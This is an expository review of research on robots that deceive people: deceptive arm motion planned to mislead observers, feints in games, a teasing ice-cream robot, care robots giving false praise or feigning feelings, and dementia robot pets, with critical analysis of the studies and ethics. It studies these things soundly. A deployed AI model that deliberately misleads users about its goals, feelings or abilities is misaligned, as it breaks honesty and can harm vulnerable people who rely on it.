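In *HAI for Deceiving People* (2011), where HAI stands for human-agent interaction, Terada and Ito regard feeling deceived as a strong sign that a person is treating the robot as something with intentions. They reason that when a robot does something unexpected, the observer can no longer make sense of it in the same way and looks for an intention that would explain the behaviour. In this case, the observer concludes that the robot was holding back in order to win.

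Asking separately about being outwitted and about predictability was a good idea, because a machine can be unpredictable without seeming to outwit anyone. Few drivers, for example, would say that a car had outwitted them by stalling without warning. In this experiment, however, both ratings changed in response to the same event, so the results do not show that feeling outwitted was more than a reaction to a failed prediction. The statement about being outwitted may also have suggested the idea to participants.

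A better test would add a robot that changed speed just as abruptly but gained nothing from it, for instance by dashing off in the wrong direction. If people found both robots equally unpredictable but felt outwitted only by the one that gained from its speed, surprise alone could not explain the feeling. Litoiu and colleagues used a similar control, a robot that cheated in order to lose, and their result makes it plausible that people would tell the two apart. The same control would suit experiments with robots that deceive by moving towards a false target, since a clumsy path can be just as hard to predict as a deceptive one.

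Even a clear result would not show whether Terada and Ito's participants believed the robot meant to deceive them or only felt outwitted. A player can feel outwitted by a chess program while knowing that it only searches through moves. Someone would have to ask the participants why they thought the robot had been slow at the start. "It was saving its speed" and "its motor was warming up" are both reasonable answers, but only the first attributes a plan to the robot.

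## Deceptive movement: false reaches and teasing handovers

A person watching an arm reach across a table can usually tell what it will pick up before it gets there. A robot can exploit this by starting its reach towards one object and finishing at another. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, worked out how a robot can plan such a reach. A longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), adds an experiment on what happens when the robot deceives repeatedly. They define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing that the robot is not moving towards its actual goal.

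### Inferring a goal from half a reach

The robot needs a model of what the observer will conclude. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so they infer the goal that would make its movement so far efficient. When the researchers asked six volunteers to draw an ordinary path for a simple robot on a screen, all six drew a straight line from start to goal.

Their formula gives the probability that an observer assigns to a goal G after the robot has moved from its start S to its current position Q:

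P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

C is the cost of the path so far. V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of finishing from Q, and V(S, G) is the lowest cost of a complete reach. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and Z scales the results so that they add up to 1. Dragan and colleagues calculated cost by adding up the square of the speed over the whole movement, which favours short, smooth paths. The fraction compares the lowest-cost reach that includes the path so far with the lowest-cost reach overall, so a bigger detour makes the goal less likely.

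In an example with invented costs, two bottles, left and right, seem equally likely targets at first, and each has a cost of 4 units to reach. The robot's target is the one on the right.

| Path so far | Cost spent | Cost left to reach the left bottle | Cost left to reach the right bottle | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right bottle | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.82 |
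| Up the middle | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Swinging out to the left | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the fraction for the right bottle is exp(−2.5 − 4.5)/exp(−4), or 0.050. For the left bottle it is exp(−2.5 − 2.0)/exp(−4), or 0.607. Dividing 0.050 by the sum of the two gives the right bottle a probability of 0.08, so the observer is 92% sure of the left bottle, which is the wrong one.

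The path already taken counts equally for both bottles, so it cancels out. The probabilities would be the same if the arm had first gone round in circles. The model observer therefore does not treat a path that makes poor sense for every goal as a sign of deception. Like the seeker in the hide-and-seek experiment, it does not account for an opponent trying to mislead it. People may be warier. When Dragan and colleagues asked another six volunteers to deceive with their own arms, one reached for the wrong object in the ordinary way, and explained that an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspicious.

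To deceive the observer, the robot looks for the path that keeps the probability of its actual goal as low as possible for the whole reach:

minimise ∫ P(actual goal | path up to time t) dt

The program starts with the efficient path and bends it gradually, avoiding obstacles. Planning a reach for an arm with seven joints took less than a second. If the program maximises the probability of the actual goal instead, it produces "legible" motion, which reveals the goal as early as possible. Honest and deceptive robots can therefore use the same observer model, much as they can use the same table of a partner's beliefs. Dragan and colleagues add that a robot could use the model to avoid deceiving people by accident.

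### Exaggerating, switching and ambiguous paths

Dragan and colleagues also asked the first six volunteers, along with a professional animator, to draw deceptive paths. Most of the volunteers' drawings followed one of three strategies, and each corresponds to a different objective in the model:

- **Exaggerating** (67% of drawings): the robot swings towards a decoy and turns away late. It maximises the probability of the decoy, which with two goals is the same as minimising the probability of the actual goal.
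- **Switching** (14%): the robot seems to change its mind. It maximises the probability of the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and that of the actual goal in the second and fourth.
- **Ambiguous** (5%): the robot keeps to the middle until the end. It minimises the difference between the probabilities of the two goals.

In another 7% of drawings, the robot simply went to the decoy and then to the actual goal.

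An ambiguous path may not count as deception under Dragan and colleagues' definition. It hides the robot's goal, but an observer who cannot decide where the robot is heading does not hold a false belief about it. However, a surprising number of people who watched such a path were confident that the robot was "clearly" going to one side while it was moving straight up the middle.

To test the paths, the researchers showed people online a video of a disc moving towards one of two targets, stopped it partway and asked where the disc was going. In a test with 234 people, the program's exaggerated path misled far more viewers than a straight one and did almost as well as the animator's. However, viewers recognised its true target sooner than they did with the animator's path, and near the end 65% picked correctly. The path that fooled people for longest was one drawn by a volunteer, which the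 program could not have produced and which circled the decoy as if hovering over it.

A second test, with 313 people, compared the three strategies at six stopping points. Exaggerating deceived the most people, followed by ambiguous paths and then switching. The model had predicted that exaggerating would work best, because only exaggerating makes the observer confidently wrong.

Dragan and colleagues then tested an exaggerated reach with a real robot arm and two bottles, again online, with 120 viewers. It deceived people far more often than a direct reach. Some viewers reasoned as the model assumes, commenting that the first movement to the left would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. Others kept their guess after the arm had begun to turn, and explained the turn as an adjustment of its grip. A few guessed correctly from the start because they had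 mistaken ideas about how the arm could bend.

### Playing against the arm

Only 12 people faced the robot arm in person. They had to guess which of two bottles it would grab and take that bottle first. After two practice rounds with direct reaches, the robot made one deceptive reach.

Seven of the twelve players thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Three of the others attributed the odd movement to the arm's design ("it had to stretch its arm out"), and two thought a programmer had drawn the path by hand. The robot had computed the path itself, but people had given it the aim of misleading the players. Players of rock-paper-scissors were more likely to see intent when a robot changed its hand to win, perhaps because a false reach is easier to mistake for clumsiness.

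After the deceptive round, players rated the robot as a better adversary and as less trustworthy. They also rated it as more engaging, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for testing four ratings, and the rise in perceived intelligence was not significant. One player thought the deception was deliberate but trusted the robot no less, because it had broken no rules. Others said they trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

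Every player experienced the deceptive reach, so the experiment cannot show how the ratings would have changed after a third honest round. Like Terada and Ito's game, it also lacked a control robot that moved just as oddly but gained no advantage from doing so.

### What happens on repetition

A robot that always exaggerates its movement towards the decoy soon becomes predictable. If there are only two possible goals, the observer can pick the other one. Dragan and colleagues modelled repeated play as a game in which the robot signals either its actual goal or the decoy, and the person either trusts or distrusts the signal. If the robot lies with probability p, a person who trusts it is right with probability 1 − p, and a person who distrusts it is right with probability p. A person who works out p will choose the response more likely to be right, so the robot does best by lying at random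 exactly half the time, which leaves the person with a 50% chance of being right either way.

In an online test of this, 51 people each watched a disc make six journeys, guessed its target at the halfway point and then saw where it went. One group saw only exaggerated paths and another only ambiguous ones. For the third, the robot took a deceptive path in the first round, when nobody expected it, and then mixed deceptive paths with honest ones.

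In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40% of people. By the sixth, exaggeration was significantly less effective than ambiguity. The mixed strategy caused the most errors overall, and people were still following its signals at the end. They would presumably have become warier in a longer game, and Dragan and colleagues expected the strategy's success rate to settle at about 50%. The mixed robot also happened to give a false signal in four of the six rounds, so a person who trusted every signal would have been wrong two-thirds of the time.

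In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021) extended the game to 20 rounds with 60 students, who watched a simulated mobile robot on a screen. The robot could use the three deceptive strategies or take a direct path, and it could end a deceptive path with one more change of direction. The direct path was honest, but Ayub and colleagues thought it would mislead people who had learned to expect a trick, because it starts out like an exaggerated path.

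For half the students, the robot picked its strategy at random each time. For the other half, it used an adaptive rule that cut a strategy's probability after each use and shared the difference among strategies it had used less. (The printed formula would raise a strategy's chance from 0.25 to 0.375 after its first use, which contradicts this description, so it is presumably a misprint.)

The students moved a slider between the two targets throughout each journey. Ayub and colleagues measured the slider's average distance from the true target, from 0 (at the true target throughout) to 1 (at the wrong target throughout). With the adaptive rule, the average error was 0.57 in the first round and stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 in the other nineteen. With random choice, the error fell, and from the fifth round on it was significantly lower than with the adaptive rule.

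A slider left untouched in the middle would also score 0.5, so after the first round the adaptive robot was, on average, keeping people uncertain rather than convincing them of the wrong target. Ayub and colleagues still count this as deception, because they include hiding the truth, but the effect is weaker than the confident mistakes people make the first time they see an exaggerated path.

It is also unclear why the adaptive rule did better. Ayub and colleagues argue that it uses the four strategies more evenly, which is true, but using them evenly over 20 rounds doesn't make the next round unpredictable. An observer who kept count could predict the adaptive robot slightly better than the random one, because a strategy becomes less likely just after the robot has used it. The students probably didn't keep count, and may have learned more from seeing the same trick twice in a row.

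Only the students in the adaptive group were asked about the robot's movement, and all of them said it was intentional. Movement repeated over twenty rounds is harder to dismiss as an accident than a single awkward reach. On seven-point scales, these students gave the robot 6.1 for entertainment and 2.2 for trust. Nobody collected these ratings for the random robot, so the adaptive rule's effect on them is unknown.

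### Feints in a chase

*Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, by de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues, describes a game in which people had to run around a field four metres square with a metre-high tower in each corner. A wheeled robot tried to knock a tower down. The player tried to secure all four by holding a button on each for ten seconds in total, and could block the robot by standing in its way.

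The robot used a revised version of Wagner and Arkin's test to decide when to deceive. It continually estimated how much each side would gain from going to each tower, and feinted when the two sides' payoffs depended heavily on each other and conflicted sharply. It then picked the two towers most valuable to it, feinted at the one the player would most want to reach, and attacked the other.

De Oliveira and colleagues divided 78 people into three groups of 26. One group played against a robot that never feinted. Another played against a "static" version, which planned its whole false path in advance. The third played against a "dynamic" version, which headed for a turning point, then swerved sharply and sped up. Players then rated their agreement with three statements. The effect size, Freeman's θ, ranges from 0 (no association between group and answer) to 1 (a perfect association).

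| Statement | θ | Difference among the groups |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot did some feints" | 0.51 | p < 0.001 |
| "The robot wanted to win" | 0.24 | p = 0.023 |
| "I had fun" | 0.22 | p = 0.011 |

Players clearly noticed the feints, and they found both feinting robots more fun than the plain one. Only the static version was significantly more likely to strike players as wanting to win (p = 0.048), though the dynamic version came close (p = 0.055). De Oliveira and colleagues take agreement that the robot wanted to win as a sign that people saw it as a rational agent, but one question is weak evidence for that.

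The feints also made the game harder. Most people beat the plain robot, about half beat the static version, and most lost to the dynamic one. A robot that nearly always loses may seem not to be trying, whether or not it feints, so difficulty could explain some of the difference in fun and apparent purpose. But people enjoyed the dynamic version about as much as the static one, even though they usually lost to it, so an even contest was not the only reason they enjoyed the game. A plain robot fast enough to win half its games would have been a useful comparison.

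### The Turkish ice cream robot

Turkish ice cream sellers are known for holding out a cone on a long rod and pulling it away when the customer reaches for it, repeating this several times before handing it over. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot that does the same.

The robot is a UR5e, a six-jointed industrial arm, fitted with a motor that twists a 55-centimetre carbon-fibre rod with an imitation cone at its tip. Magnets hold the cone to the rod so that a person can pull it off. Magnets also hold the rod to the motor so that the rod comes loose in a collision. The rod turns small movements of the arm into large, fast movements of the cone. A sensor below the person's hand tracks the hand 120 times a second. To make up for delays, the program predicts where the hand will be 0.15 seconds later.

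From videos of real sellers, Kim and colleagues identified four features of the routine: least effort, near misses, misdirection and exaggeration. They then programmed five tricks:

| Trick | What the cone does | Classed as misdirection? |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing | Hops from side to side in ever wider semicircles | Yes |
| Twisting | Flips to the side away from the hand while the rod's base stays still | No |
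| Large arc | Waits until the hand is close, then escapes in a huge arc | Yes |
| Continuous arc | Keeps moving round a circle to the side opposite the hand | Yes |
| Dancing | Backs out of reach and waves about in circles | No |

The continuous arc draws people into chasing the cone round the circle, although they would do better to reach straight across. After the dance, the robot holds out the cone and lets the person take it.

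Kim and colleagues recruited 91 people and analysed the answers of 90, because an equipment failure lost one person's data. They told participants that the study was about robots handing things over, without mentioning tricks. Each person received one straight handover and one with all five tricks, in random order, and filled in the same questionnaires after each. Comparing each person's two sets of answers controls for some people giving higher ratings than others.

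The published effect size is partial eta squared, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that the type of handover accounts for, after setting aside how high or low each person generally rates. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Rating | With the tricks, it | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived deception | rose | 0.52 |
| Challenge | rose | 0.56 |
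| Pleasure | rose | 0.45 |
| Engagement | rose | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | rose | 0.06 |
| Person's own sense of competence | fell | 0.62 |
| Reliability | fell | 0.50 |
| Perceived safety | fell | 0.50 |
| Transparency | fell | 0.36 |
| Benevolence | fell | 0.27 |
| Ethics | fell | 0.15 |

Most of these effects are very large. Judging from the test statistic, perceived safety fell by an average of about one standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, roughly five people in six felt less safe with the tricks than without them.

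People therefore enjoyed the teasing robot more but trusted it less, as players had tended to in Dragan and colleagues' much smaller bottle game. Any robot that seems to offer a cone and then fails to hand it over would seem less reliable, but people also judged this one less benevolent and less ethical, even though they had lost only a few seconds and a plastic ice cream.

The length of the routine made little difference. Kim and colleagues gave a third of the participants the standard routine, a third a version half as long, and a third a version twice as long. The three groups' ratings of the deceptive handover did not differ significantly on any measure. With about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but most of the change evidently occurred even with the shortest routine.

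The only hint that the routine's length mattered came from the price people said they would pay for an ice cream served by the robot. The group with the longest routine named $9.87 after the tricks and $4.59 after the straight handover, while the other two groups showed no significant difference. But the figures are noisy, since the groups' average prices for the same straight handover ranged from $4.51 to $8.06, and Kim and colleagues also advise caution.

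### Is a feint still deception when everyone expects it?

De Oliveira and colleagues argue that nobody will blame a robot for feinting in a competitive game, because opponents expect feints. They contrast this with cheating, which breaks the rules and would get a human player thrown out. This is a good argument that feinting is acceptable, but it does not show that a feint isn't deception. A goalkeeper who has consented to the game and knows that penalty takers feint can still form a false belief about where the ball will go and dive the wrong way.

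A feint fails if the person recognises it in time. The mixed strategy kept working because knowing that a robot often feints does not reveal whether the current reach is a feint. If the robot feints every time, anyone who notices the pattern can infer its real target by reversing the signal. By Bond and Robinson's definition, the feint is then no longer deception, because it no longer tends to benefit the robot. Always exaggerating was approaching this point by the sixth round of Dragan and colleagues' experiment.

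The ice cream routine is harder to classify because the customer can be mistaken about both where the cone will go next and whether it is really being offered. Kim and colleagues classify twisting and dancing as involving no misdirection, and a cone that just moves away from an approaching hand need not create a false belief about its path. But holding out a cone invites the customer to take it, and until the end that invitation is false whichever trick follows. Someone who knows the routine will no longer believe the invitation, but may still grab at the wrong place when the cone swings round.

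For that person, much of the performance is closer to a magic show than to a lie. Participants in the experiment had less warning, because they met the tricks only once, in a laboratory, and had been told only that the study concerned handovers. The first withdrawal could therefore fairly count as deception, even if the fifth did not. It is unknown whether trust would recover once people knew the joke, because no participant took part a second time.

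A robot that feints at a tower gains if the player stays fooled, but the ice cream seller's trick is meant to be discovered within a second, since the near miss is the entertainment. In Shim and Arkin's terms, this makes the trick at least partly other-oriented, and the rise in pleasure suggests that people did benefit from it.

### Deceit, or a fast rod near the hand?

Kim and colleagues attribute the fall in perceived safety to the deceptive behaviour itself. They found no evidence that people felt unsafe because they had failed to get the cone. Those who got the cone rated safety at 3.90 on average and those who did not rated it at 4.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

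This rules out one alternative explanation but not the more obvious one that speed, closeness or predictability made the difference. In the straight handover, the arm brought the cone to the person and waited, whereas in the deceptive one it repeatedly swung a rod quickly past their hand. The tricks differed from the straight handover in all three ways as well as in deceit, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

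Research on honest robots suggests that movement alone could account for a good part of the fall. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) cites earlier findings that people feel safer around industrial arms that move slowly and keep their distance. In *CALM* (2026), 41 people had to stop an approaching robot, and 39 named distance as a reason while 35 named its speed. The closest comparison is *Intent-Handover* (2025), which covers ordinary handovers. When the researchers switched off the function that kept the robot's gripper away from the person's hand, average perceived safety fell from 6.1 to 4.7.

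The shape of the path may matter less, at least when the robot is not trying to fool anyone. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022) found no significant differences in perceived safety or predictability between several ways of moving an object towards a person, and suggested testing speed instead.

Movement could also explain some of the lost trust. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a systematic review, lists faster movement and unpredictability among the factors that can lower trust or raise anxiety. Deceit is more likely to be why the robot seemed less transparent and less well-meaning, since it is harder to see why speed alone would have that effect. Even so, people may have rated the robot lower on both because it withheld the cone, which it could have done openly.

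An experiment could separate these causes. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) describes a design that independently varied an arm's speed, its overlap with the space where the person's hand worked, and the legibility of its movements. For the ice cream robot, the most useful addition would be a version in which the robot first announces that it will swing the cone about for ten seconds and then hand it over. The rod would move just as fast and as close to the hand, but the offer would no longer be false. If people still felt unsafe, the movement would be the cause. A slow version with no announcement would test a false offer without a fast rod.

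Predictability is the only factor that no design can fully separate from deceit, because a feint that people can predict will not fool them. A robot can still move unpredictably without misleading anyone.

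## Care robots: false praise and displayed feelings

Besides robots that fool people for amusement, such as the Turkish ice cream robot, roboticists have proposed robots that deceive patients for the sake of their health, as human carers sometimes do. Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, mention placebos and a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home, which protects residents with Alzheimer's disease who wander off looking for a bus home. They also cite a rehabilitation machine that understated how hard patients were pushing, so that they pushed harder. Their own experiment tested praise for wrong answers, a gentler falsehood.

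### Praise for wrong answers

Thirty-four people aged 58 to 95 sorted pills into weekly organisers, a common exercise for patients with Parkinson's disease. While they worked, they occasionally heard a recorded string of letters, such as "L K H C Q T R", and were asked to name the third letter from the end (here, Q). They didn't know when a string would stop, so they had to keep the latest three letters in mind. Each round included ten of these questions.

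Every participant did two rounds. In one, a small NAO humanoid reacted to each answer with a happy or a disappointed gesture. In the other, a monitor turned green or red. Half the participants always got honest feedback. The other half got honest feedback until they had made more than two mistakes, and then the robot and the monitor reacted to wrong answers as if they were right. The robot gave each deceived participant between one and three false signals, 1.93 on average.

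Shim and Arkin expected the false praise to improve performance, but it did not. The deceived group answered an average of 5.33 of the ten questions correctly, and the group given honest feedback answered 6.6. The paper reports no significant difference (p = 0.5), but the averages and spreads printed beside that result would give a p-value below 0.05, so one of these figures is presumably a misprint.

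The deceived group found the work easier. They gave lower ratings on all six of the 21-point scales in NASA's Task Load Index questionnaire. Three of the differences were significant: effort (p = 0.006), time pressure (p = 0.009) and frustration (p = 0.044). Shim and Arkin emphasise the lower frustration, but it is the only one of the three that is no longer significant after a standard correction for testing six scales at once.

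They suggest that the deceived participants were more engaged. But participants used the effort scale to rate how hard they worked, so a lower rating could equally mean that they eased off once the robot seemed pleased with them, which would also fit their lower scores. Easing off would be a bad result in rehabilitation, and the opposite of what happened with the machine that understated patients' force.

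It is surprising that so little false praise had any effect. The deceived group gave 4.66 wrong answers on average, and the robot reacted happily to 1.93 of them, so the group saw about 2.7 disappointed gestures. The other group saw about 3.4, a difference of less than one gesture over ten questions.

Money may explain part of the result. Participants believed they would earn $15 for fast sorting with at most one wrong answer, $10 for somewhat slower sorting with fewer than three wrong answers, and $5 otherwise. Everyone got $15, so the experimenters deceived both groups about pay. A third mistake would have cut a participant's pay to $5, and the false praise began at about that point. Participants who received it may have felt less frustrated because they thought they could still earn more than $5.

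With about 17 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. It cannot rule out that false praise moderately helps or harms performance, and the workload results need repeating with more people. It also provides little evidence about patients, since Shim and Arkin recruited older adults in general, at least 25 of whom had a university degree. The robot lied only about letters. False praise for the pill sorting would be far riskier, because a patient could repeat a sorting mistake at home with real medicine.

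The comparison between the robot and the monitor rests on firmer ground, because every participant rated both on five-point scales:

| The feedback was | Robot | Monitor | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to ignore | 2.44 | 3.00 | 0.023 |
| Helpful | 3.53 | 3.14 | 0.036 |
| Trustworthy | 4.42 | 4.02 | 0.045 |
| Humanlike | 2.64 | 1.96 | < 0.001 |
| Conscious | 4.08 | 2.94 | < 0.001 |
| Interactive | 3.94 | 1.91 | < 0.001 |

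One participant described "a sense of wanting to please the robot" that the monitor did not produce. Participants also answered slightly more questions correctly with the robot (6.41 against 5.38), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The table combines results from people who got honest feedback and people who got false feedback, and Shim and Arkin do not report whether the robot's lies worked better than the monitor's. The ratings show that people preferred the robot's feedback, but not that the robot was a more effective liar.

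When Shim and Arkin asked about the ethics, the average answers were close to neutral. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants averaged 3.24 for the statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 for the statement that it should always be honest. Acceptance rose slightly when the question named a specific context. Shim and Arkin conclude that people can accept such deception when the context is specific and appropriate. The results support a weaker conclusion, because an average near 3 can come from undecided people or from a mix of mild approval and mild disapproval.

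### Friendly talk and attachment

Even the honest NAO, which correctly signaled wrong answers with a disappointed gesture, misled people by appearing disappointed when it was not. Danaher calls this superficial-state deception. It is common in care and therapy robots because a friendly manner seems to make them work better.

Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, examined whether users regard a robot's displayed feelings as deception. They were responding to BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics under which designers should avoid "unnecessary anthropomorphization" and deception about a machine's robotic nature. In their first study, 92 people exercised with the humanoid robot Pepper and could stop whenever they liked. One version of the robot expressed goodwill, for instance by saying it was pleased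 to meet them. Another claimed to share their tastes in exercise. People did significantly more repetitions with either version than with a neutral robot that talked for just as long.

The researchers then explained why such talk might count as deceptive and asked participants what they thought. Only 3 of the 52 who had met a friendly version called it deceptive and unacceptable. Many others answered that a robot obviously has no feelings and follows its program, or that human therapists also ask how patients are without always caring. One participant knew that Pepper did not care but said its concern "did kind of feel genuine", which Sætra would call partial deception.

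Some participants objected instead that Pepper seemed to be watching them exercise but did not notice their mistakes. Patients could be injured if this false impression led them to rely on the robot to correct a harmful movement. It also counts as deception whatever one thinks about feelings in machines, because users can check whether the robot notices mistakes.

For a second study, Winkle and colleagues wrote a more honest script. The "lower risk" robot mentioned that people had built and programmed it. It didn't claim to sympathise, but told the patient that other people also found the exercises hard, and it suggested that the therapist would be impressed. The "higher risk" robot expressed feelings of its own, and a control robot only gave instructions. Online, 121 people watched videos of all three with an actor playing the patient, and rated them on five-point scales:

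| Rating | Control | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Likeability | 3.31 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Expertise | 3.66 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Responsibility it should have for monitoring the patient | 2.34 | 2.71 | 2.94 |

The more honest robot achieved about four-fifths of the improvement in goodwill and likeability and nearly all of the improvement in trustworthiness and expertise. These ratings therefore give little support to the argument that a coach has to feign feelings. However, the study used videos and did not measure exercise, and more people chose the higher-risk robot as the most motivating (67 against 41).

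The last row of the table shows that viewers were willing to give the robot that expressed feelings more responsibility for monitoring, even though all three robots guided the patient through exercises in the same way. Viewers still wanted the human therapist to have more responsibility than any of the robots. But the result suggests that feigned sympathy can make a machine seem more observant than it is.

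Winkle and colleagues conclude that the ethical risk is low for the general population and that users should be able to choose how humanlike their robot is. They tested only non-vulnerable adults and say that robots for vulnerable people need expert guidance.

One meeting is also too short for anyone to grow attached to a robot. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), van Maris, Zook and colleagues followed residents of two retirement villages who met the robot Pepper eight times over four weeks. Each time, Pepper talked to them for five to eight minutes about the Seven Wonders of the World, while an experimenter out of sight prompted each step. In its emotive mode, it spoke at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger arm movements for happy material, and did the opposite for sad material. Of the 14 people in the analysis, ten met both the emotive and neutral versions, and four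 met only the neutral one.

The ten people gave the two versions similar ratings. Compared with the other four, they saw the robot as more of a social being (p = 0.046) and agreed more strongly that they had feelings for it (p = 0.04). These are two results out of many tests, and comparing ten people with four can reliably detect only very large differences. The lack of significant effects in this study is therefore not evidence that emotional displays are harmless.

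Attachment to Pepper was low for five people, medium for seven and high for two. The two highly attached people had both met the emotive version, and their attachment was already high after four sessions and stayed high. In the final interview, the researchers defined emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had engaged in it. Three people said it had, including the two who were highly attached. All three considered it acceptable because they thought a robot without emotions would be unpleasant to talk to.

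People seem to be able to become attached to a robot while knowing that its feelings are a pretence, so telling users the truth may not prevent their distress when someone takes the robot away. But the interviewers defined deception simply as a robot displaying emotions that may give a wrong idea of its abilities, so agreeing with the definition did not require much insight. The sample also left out the people who might be most at risk, since 13 of the 14 participants had a partner and did not feel lonely, and van Maris and colleagues excluded two residents who scored low on a cognitive test.

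### Robots for people with dementia

*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met robots, mostly imitation animals. Many of the robots had lifelike features. A NAO robot swayed slightly while silent, as if breathing, some robot pets had a heartbeat, and a humanoid called Ryan said it was feeling hungry.

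People often responded as they would to a living creature. When a baby robot called Hiro cried, one woman tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy, and another person worried, "I can't breastfeed him." Some people became distressed because a robot cat kept meowing and they could not give it what it seemed to want. When staff took a robot dog away for cleaning, one person screamed and went looking for it.

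Treating a robot as if it were alive does not prove that a person believes it is. Adults talk to dolls and cry at films without being deceived. One person who remarked that a robot cat had two broken legs added, "Good job it's not real!" Beliefs about a robot can also change from day to day. One person in a Swedish study sometimes recognised a robot cat as a machine and at other times thought it was real, especially when it purred and seemed to breathe.

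Wang and colleagues therefore propose defining deception as an uncorrected misattribution. They draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive judgement from slower, deliberate reasoning. A person hears purring and intuitively takes the robot for a contented cat. If slower reasoning corrects this impression, or the person is knowingly playing along, there is no deception. The person is deceived if the impression stays uncorrected and leaves them with a false belief about what the robot is, intends or feels.

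This definition explains why a robot that did not deceive someone in the morning can deceive them in the evening. Unlike Bond and Robinson's definition, it does not require the false signal to benefit anyone, and unlike the traditional one, it does not require intent. Its drawback is that observers cannot see whether someone's slower reasoning has corrected an impression. Most of the reviewed evidence comes from carers and researchers describing what people did, so it does not show how many of those people were deceived in this sense. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for accounts from people with dementia themselves.

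Carers also contribute to the illusion. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff introduced the robot. In four, staff introduced it as a robot, in one they treated it as a human baby, and in two they left its nature open or varied the description. In the study where descriptions varied most, staff introduced a robot called Sanne seven times as a floor cleaner, six times as a cat and five times as "it". Thirteen studies described what staff told people later, and in five of these, staff kept up the illusion, for example by telling a patient that a robot seal liked him. None of the 26 studies reported that participants were told the truth afterwards.

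Most of the studies described improvements such as better mood, less loneliness or more conversation, but only nine measured changes with numbers, and few of those changes were statistically significant. The reviewers also could not establish which features of the robots led to which beliefs. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has to be deceived for the robots to help, and much of the moral dispute depends on the answer.

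### What is wrong with a pretended feeling?

Robert Sparrow gave the classic argument against robot companions after Sony's robot dog AIBO became popular. In outline, Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, reasons as follows:

1. People benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they take it for something that can return their affection.
2. It cannot return their affection, so they have to delude themselves.
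3. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately, and this self-delusion violates it.
4. It is therefore wrong to make robots that rely on or encourage the delusion.

The claim that people must be deluded to benefit from a robot pet is open to doubt. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* points out that fiction moves people who know the characters do not exist. If a robot pet can affect its owner in the same way, the owner need not be deluded. This is consistent with the two residents who were highly attached to Pepper even though they called its emotions deceptive. The argument fails, however, for anyone who no longer knows that they are dealing with a fiction.

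The duty to see accurately is also hard to apply to people with dementia, because nobody can have a duty to do what their illness prevents. Sparrow's conclusion about makers can still hold, but it needs a different basis, such as a duty not to exploit people's inability to see accurately.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that a robot has no thoughts or experiences, so creating the illusion that it does is deceptive. A false belief can arise and harm the person who holds it even if nobody meant to deceive, so the designer's good intentions are no defence. Van Maris and colleagues warn that a person who believes in a robot's feelings may put its welfare before their own or trust its advice uncritically. The Sharkeys accept that a robot that creates this illusion may also relieve isolation and give people something to talk about, so on their view, whether it is wrong depends on how the false belief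 affects the person.

Danaher argues that a consistent display of feeling is usually not deception, because behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings. This is a better defence of imagined robots than of existing ones. A robot pet that coos when stroked, but never learns who its owner is and never sacrifices anything, shows far less of the behaviour that leads people to believe in a friend's affection.

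Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, compares technologies such as social robots to magic and performance. He argues that the user, the robot and the setting create the illusion together, which makes it hard to judge a robot apart from the people who present it. The comparison also offers a way to judge a robot's performance, by whether users know they are watching one, as audiences at a magic show do.

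Sætra, like the Sharkeys, starts from the effect on the person deceived, but also worries about the effect on everyone else. People cooperate because they can usually rely on social signals such as a smile or a worried tone. If machines routinely fake those signals, Sætra argues, people may come to trust them less, even from other people. This long-term harm is plausible, but none of the experiments with care robots lasted long enough or covered enough people to test it.

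### A robotic seal and a patient called Max

The best-known care robot is Paro, a white, furry imitation of a baby harp seal. According to Quartz's *Robots could save the world from its aging problem*, Paro coos and turns towards a person who strokes it and talks softly, and it stops and tries something else if someone speaks to it sharply. Its designers chose a seal partly because a robot dog might remind someone of being bitten, whereas hardly anyone has bad memories of seals.

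Wang and colleagues quote a scene from a hospital study by Hung and colleagues. A staff member shows Paro to Max, a patient with dementia, and explains that it is a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. Later a staff member tells him, "I think it likes you." Paro looks at him and coos. Max asks whether it likes him, teases it when it turns away, and finally cheers, "Yes, you like me."

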